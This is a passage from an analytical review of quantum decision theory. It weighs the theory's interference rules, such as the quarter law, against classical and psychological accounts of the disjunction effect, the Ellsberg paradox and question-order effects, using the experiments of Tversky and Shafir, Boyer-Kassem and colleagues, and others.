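The two network rules predict the St Petersburg results badly. Most people there refused in every condition, and both rules shift probability towards the less common choice, which was accepting. The similarity rule's prediction is close for one online group, but only because s is barely above zero (0.007). If s had been slightly negative, the prediction would have been 0.33.

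The constant angle does better than the quarter law in all three cases, mainly because it predicts smaller effects. But for both online groups, the classical average is more accurate than any of the interference rules. All four interference rules predict less gambling when the result is unknown, but the people who saw the unknown bets first gambled more. Only the dynamic model here has a mechanism for the effect of order, and Broekaert and colleagues set its carry-over angle using answers from the same people whose choices it was meant to explain.

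## Does interference explain the effect or only describe it?

Critics can judge QDT by the high standard that Yukalov and Sornette set for quantum explanations of choice. In their 2013 paper on the conditions for interference, they complain that most researchers start from an observation, build a model that contains interference and fit its parameters to the same observation. They ask for a general theory, with rules for when interference can occur and numerical predictions that need no fitted parameters. They also want researchers to test those predictions on situations that did not motivate the theory.

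### A phase for almost any result

The same paper defines the interference term, q, as the observed acceptance rate minus the classical average. The angle is then calculated from q, so every result within the formula's limits has an angle. Those limits are wide. Given the known-outcome rates in the 1992 gamble, they allow any acceptance rate from 0.28 to almost 1. If the coin is fair and the two known rates are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the formula allows, by an independent calculation, an average of π/6, or about 52%, of all possible rates for the unknown case.

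The results of the fair-coin experiments at Stanford, Salzburg, Wichita and St Petersburg, and of the three online groups at the original stakes, range from large falls in acceptance through almost no change to clear rises. All twelve results lie within the limits, so the formula can describe each of them, but it doesn't explain why one group gambled less and another gambled more.

Calculating a quantity from what is left over can be legitimate. Physicists also work out the phase in a double-slit experiment from the pattern on the detector. But they can then use that phase to predict how the pattern will change if they lengthen one route by a known amount. QDT has no rule that connects a change in the experiment to a change in the angle. Surov and colleagues' constant angle comes closest to such a rule, and it worked well in St Petersburg but badly online.

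A defender can also point out that QDT restricts where interference may appear, for example by forbidding it when someone knows that they have won. But the theory takes its classical terms from the choices of people who know the result, so interference in those cases is zero by construction and no experiment could find any. The quarter law is the better reply, because it predicts the size of the leftover before anyone has observed it. QDT's claim to explain the effect depends on that law, and in the repetitions the average leftover was half the predicted size or less.

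### One quarter without vectors

Averaging the two known rates and subtracting 0.25 gives exactly the same predictions as the quarter law, without using probability amplitudes. Yukalov takes this difficulty seriously in his later work. *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* lists the need for added assumptions and Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler of two theories that explain the same facts, among the reasons many researchers are sceptical of quantum models.

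The review does not rebut these two points. It replies that analogies between quantum measurement and choice can suggest practical methods, and that comparing the two approaches helps researchers choose the simpler one.

In 2011 Yukalov and Sornette defended the approach more confidently, giving two examples of quantum methods applied to classical problems. One was Shor's algorithm, a quantum procedure for factoring large numbers. The other was van Enk and Pike's (2002) argument that any quantum game is equivalent to a classical game with extra conditions. Both examples show that quantum mathematics can be applied to a classical problem without contradiction. But van Enk and Pike's result also suggests that a classical version will usually be available. Shor's algorithm is valuable because it is far faster than any known classical method. By that standard, quantum mathematics should give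 a theory of choice something that simple subtraction does not.

Unlike a flat subtraction, the interference formula limits the size of the effect according to the joint probabilities. But the quarter law does not include those limits, so the tested predictions do not come from the specifically quantum part of the theory.

### Three situations, three probabilities

Gelastopoulos and Le Mens raise a more basic objection. They argue that classical probability never predicted an acceptance rate of 0.64, because the law of total probability does not link the acceptance rates of people who know the result to the rate among people who don't.

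Suppose that the coin tosses had been real and that 100 people had not yet heard their results. About 50 of them would have won and 50 would have lost. Since neither half knows, both should accept at the same rate, which was 0.36 in the 1992 experiment. The law then gives:

½ × 0.36 + ½ × 0.36 = 0.36

The law of total probability holds exactly. It gives 0.64 only if winners who don't know that they won behave like winners who do, and no rule of probability requires that. We don't need a new kind of probability to explain why people who don't know whether it is raining often look out of the window, while people who know that it is raining, or know that it is dry, have no need to.

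Broekaert and colleagues worded the unknown case carefully, but this does not remove the problem, because people who have heard the result still have information that others lack.

Other quantum-like theorists start from the separate situations. In their models, a probability exists only for a question that someone actually asks, in the circumstances in which they ask it. Andrei Khrennikov and Emmanuel Haven built such a framework for violations of the sure-thing principle. *The Ellsberg paradox* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2016) describes their framework as much more general than either classical probability or standard quantum theory.

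On this view, a classical theorist can assign a separate probability to each situation, but that alone predicts nothing about how the situations are related. Quantum theory calculates all the probabilities from one state, which restricts the possible combinations. This is a good reply in principle, but its strength depends on how tight the restriction is. In QDT, the choice rates in the two known conditions typically leave open about half of all possible rates in the unknown condition. The reply also changes the question, because if the effect does not refute classical probability, quantum-like models have to compete with any other account of how information affects people's choices, including psychological ones.

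### Missing reasons and unconsidered cases

According to Tversky and Shafir, a winner can afford to risk another $100 and a loser has a chance to win the money back, but someone who does not know the result lacks a clear reason to play and may prefer to wait for one.

Anthony Bastardi and Eldar Shafir found a case of such waiting in 1998. They asked people whether they would buy a CD player when their amplifier also needed a repair. Among those who knew the warranty had expired and the repair would cost $90, 91% chose to buy the CD player. Even more chose to buy it when they knew the warranty would cover the repair. Among those who didn't know whether the warranty still applied, only 26% chose to buy it straight away, and nearly 70% chose to wait until they found out.

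QDT would have difficulty explaining these figures. At most 9% of people who knew about the warranty declined to buy, so interference could raise that share to no more than 18%, but 74% of those who did not know did not buy immediately. The comparison is somewhat unfair to QDT, because people can wait only when there is something to wait for. Still, the pattern fits well with the idea that people look for reasons for their choices.

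Tversky and Shafir's prospect-theory version is more precise, but it wrongly predicts that people will gamble more as the stakes rise. Broekaert and colleagues tried logarithmic and exponential utility functions in place of the usual power function, but neither corrected this prediction.

Economists have studied a related failure, which they call a failure of contingent reasoning, in which people do not work out what would follow in each possible case. Alejandro Martínez-Marquina, Muriel Niederle and Emanuel Vespa (2019), in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, compared two versions of a problem about buying companies. In one, people made an offer for a single company that was equally likely to have a low or a high value. In the other, they made one offer that applied to two companies, one of each value. The best offer and most of the arithmetic are the same in both versions, but people found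 the best offer more often in the second, which had no uncertainty. Uncertainty about which case is real therefore makes the cases harder to think through, beyond the difficulty of having several to consider.

Ignacio Esponda and Vespa applied this idea to Savage's rule in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle* (2024). They studied problems, including auctions and the Ellsberg paradox, in which a person's choice matters only in some cases. They presented each problem in its usual form and in a form that directed attention to those cases. People often chose differently in the two forms, and these differences accounted for a large part of the familiar anomalies. This agrees with Tversky and Shafir's finding that people obeyed the sure-thing principle once they were aware of what they would do after each outcome.

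A defender of QDT can object that "reasons" are too vague to test, because a researcher can usually name a reason that people had or lacked, whatever they choose. If acceptance rises when the result is unknown, for example, curiosity might count as a reason to play. The objection is weaker against the explanation based on failures of contingent reasoning, because an experimenter can make people consider each case and see whether the effect disappears. But that explanation is incomplete, because it covers why people might fail to notice that they would accept either way but doesn't predict whether they will then accept or refuse.

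### Is uncertainty aversion easier to test?

Uncertainty aversion does give a direction in advance, provided everyone agrees which option counts as acting. Its best-known evidence is the Ellsberg paradox, in which people can win a prize by drawing a ball of a certain colour from one of two urns. One urn contains equal numbers of each colour, and the other contains the same colours in unknown proportions. People have no reason to expect any colour more than another, so the chance of winning seems the same for both urns.

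Yukalov and Sornette treat the two options as equal in utility, so they differ only in the interference term. Because a more certain gain is more attractive in their theory, the known urn should be the more popular choice. If each option has a utility factor of ½, the quarter law predicts that 75% of people will choose the known urn.

But whether people prefer the known or the unknown urn depends on the odds. al-Nowaihi and Dhami discuss an experiment by Dimmock and colleagues (2015), who changed the proportions in the known urn until each of 666 people found the two urns equally good. When the original chance of winning was 0.5, people on average found the unknown urn only as good as a known chance of 0.40, so they disliked the unknown urn. When the original chance was 0.1, they found it as good as a known chance of 0.22, so they preferred the unknown urn. A rule that always makes the uncertain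 gain less attractive gets this second case wrong.

Other results suggest that the aversion isn't simply fear of the unknown. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami cite experiments in which it disappeared when people were sure that nobody would learn which urn they had chosen, as if they had been worried about looking foolish. In another experiment, people still preferred the known urn after hearing that every colour in the other urn was equally likely. Uncertainty aversion is easier to test than missing reasons, but its simple form fails some of the tests. A more flexible version could let the sign depend on the odds or on who is watching, but QDT would then need a rule for that dependence too.

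### A quantum model without fitted parameters

The full title of al-Nowaihi and Dhami's paper asks whether the Ellsberg paradox is a challenge to quantum decision theory. They use that name for quantum models of choice in general, and they end up defending one. Their criticisms concern three other models:

- Busemeyer and Bruza's model has a free parameter whose sign decides whether people like or dislike ambiguity. One person's parameter can't have both signs, so it cannot explain someone who prefers the unknown urn at low odds and the known urn at high odds.
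- Aerts and colleagues' model drops the assumption that unknown colours are equally likely and chooses the proportions to fit the data.
- Khrennikov and Haven's model no longer explains the paradox if one keeps that assumption.

None of these criticisms applies directly to Yukalov and Sornette's theory, because its quarter law has no fitted parameter and the theory bases the sign of the interference term on uncertainty aversion.

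In al-Nowaihi and Dhami's own model, people simplify the unknown urn. They imagine someone filling it with two balls, each a copy of a ball drawn at random from the known urn. If the known urn wins with probability p, the imagined urn contains two winning balls with probability p² and one winning ball with probability 2p(1 − p). Classical probability then gives a chance of winning of p² + ½ × 2p(1 − p), which equals p, so the paradox remains. Quantum rules for combining the same possibilities give different answers:

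| Chance with the known urn (and classical prediction) | Quantum prediction | Observed average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.171 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.695 | 0.69 |

The quantum rules contribute something to the explanation here, because no prediction follows from the same assumption about the urn without them. But the fit at 0.1 is worse than the paper reports. The paper's test divides the gap of 0.049 by 0.25, the standard deviation among individuals, and finds no significant difference. A test of an average should use the standard error, which is about 0.01 for 666 people. This makes the gap about five standard errors, though the other two predictions are still acceptable.

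al-Nowaihi, Dhami and Wei (2018), in *Quantum Decision Theory and the Ellsberg Paradox*, tested the model again with Chinese students and found that it agreed with their choices. They also compared it with a leading classical model, in which people weight probabilities differently depending on the source of the uncertainty. Three tests of forecasting accuracy found no significant difference between the two. The quantum model has the advantage that it needs no weighting function. However, al-Nowaihi and colleagues stress that no mathematical structure makes testable predictions by itself. In their model, the quantum rules need the assumption about how people imagine the urn, just as QDT needs assumptions about priors and fear.

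### Tests that QDT escapes

The most direct published tests of quantum-like models use pairs of questions. In the simplest of these models, each answer corresponds to a single direction in a two-dimensional space, and giving an answer moves the person's state to that answer's direction. The probability of the second answer then depends only on the angle between the two answers' directions, which is the same in either order. The probability of answering yes to B after answering yes to A must therefore equal the probability of answering yes to A after answering yes to B. Physicists call this equality the law of reciprocity.

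Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci tested the law in 72 experiments, most of them American opinion surveys (*Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, 2015). The law failed in 65. In the other seven, the order of the questions made no detectable difference, so a classical model would fit those data just as well. The result rules out the simplest quantum models for these data, but not more general models, called degenerate, in which an answer corresponds to a plane or a larger space.

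Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci then turned to the conjunction fallacy. In *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (2016), they asked French students whether Linda was a feminist and whether she was a bank teller, in one order or the other. Reciprocity requires that, among students who say yes to the first question, the same percentage say yes to the second in either order. In the unpaid version, 13 of the 167 students who were first asked whether she was a bank teller said yes, and 7 of those 13 (54%) then said she was a feminist. In the other order, 62 of 187 said she was a feminist, and only 5 of those 62 (8%) then said she was a bank teller.

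The law failed in all seven tasks they ran, which used four different stories. Two further tests also apply to the degenerate models:

- The models can produce the conjunction fallacy only if the order of the questions matters. In two of the seven tasks, the order changed the answers so little that Boyer-Kassem and colleagues counted it as no effect. This depends on their decision to ignore differences below ten percentage points.
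- The share of people who give different answers to the two questions must be the same in both orders. For Linda in the unpaid version, it was 55% with the bank teller question first and 35% with the feminist question first. Only this task clearly failed the test, and the same rule had held across 70 national surveys.

These results apply to models by Franco, by Busemeyer and Bruza, and by Pothos and Busemeyer, among others. They don't apply to QDT, which has no law of reciprocity. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues acknowledge this and doubt that anyone could test Yukalov and Sornette's theory in the same way. Yukalov and Sornette had already rejected the symmetry in 2013, arguing that ordinary conditional probabilities are not symmetric, so a symmetric rule cannot generalise them. QDT avoids the problem by giving each event its own space and then combining the spaces.

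The drawback of that choice, as Boyer-Kassem and colleagues show, is that an ordinary measurement in such a combined space can never make "feminist and bank teller" more probable than "bank teller". QDT avoids this restriction by representing the unresolved prospect with a single vector instead of an ordinary projector. Neither set of tests involved the two-stage gamble, so they are not direct evidence against the dynamic model of the disjunction effect either.

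### Fitting the term to lotteries

Later versions of QDT respond to the charge that one fixed number cannot suit every choice. *Quantum decision theory in simple risky choices* had already found that the quarter law described groups well but needed refinement for individuals. Vincent, Kovalenko and colleagues (2016), in *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory*, let the interference term depend on the lotteries. For options A and B, their term has the form:

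q(A) = smaller of f(A) and f(B) × tanh[a(U_A − U_B)]

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the probabilities stay between 0 and 1. The utility factors f come from a version of prospect theory that gives choice probabilities. U is a separate measure of each lottery's value that is especially sensitive to large losses, and a controls the strength of the term.

One quantum decision model adds an interference term to prospect theory. In a lottery experiment with 142 people and two sessions, it described the first session significantly better than prospect theory alone, for the group and for individuals, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. It also predicted the second session better. The improvement came mostly from lotteries with big losses. Ferro, Kovalenko and Sornette (2021) later added a similar term to both prospect theory and rank-dependent utility, a related theory.

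Vincent, Kovalenko and colleagues also explained how often people changed their minds between the sessions. If everyone chooses a lottery with probability 0.75, 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5%, of people should switch. This supports QDT's claim that choice is partly random, but any theory with fixed choice probabilities predicts the same rate.

The model's success in the second session is better evidence than its good fit to the first. Setting a to zero turns the model back into prospect theory, and a more flexible model nearly always fits better. However, the second session used the same people and the same lotteries, so it does not show that the model can predict new choices. The formula contains no amplitudes or angles. It adds a second judgement of value to the first, which a classical theory with two influences on choice could do equally well. The results suggest that this version of prospect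 theory underestimates people's dislike of large losses, but do not settle whether interference occurs.

The fitted model does not explain the disjunction effect on its own. Its interference term depends on the possible payoffs, and hiding the result of a coin toss that has already happened does not change those payoffs. The term could change only if people who don't know the result consider different payoffs from those who do. Tversky and Shafir proposed such a difference in their prospect-theory account.
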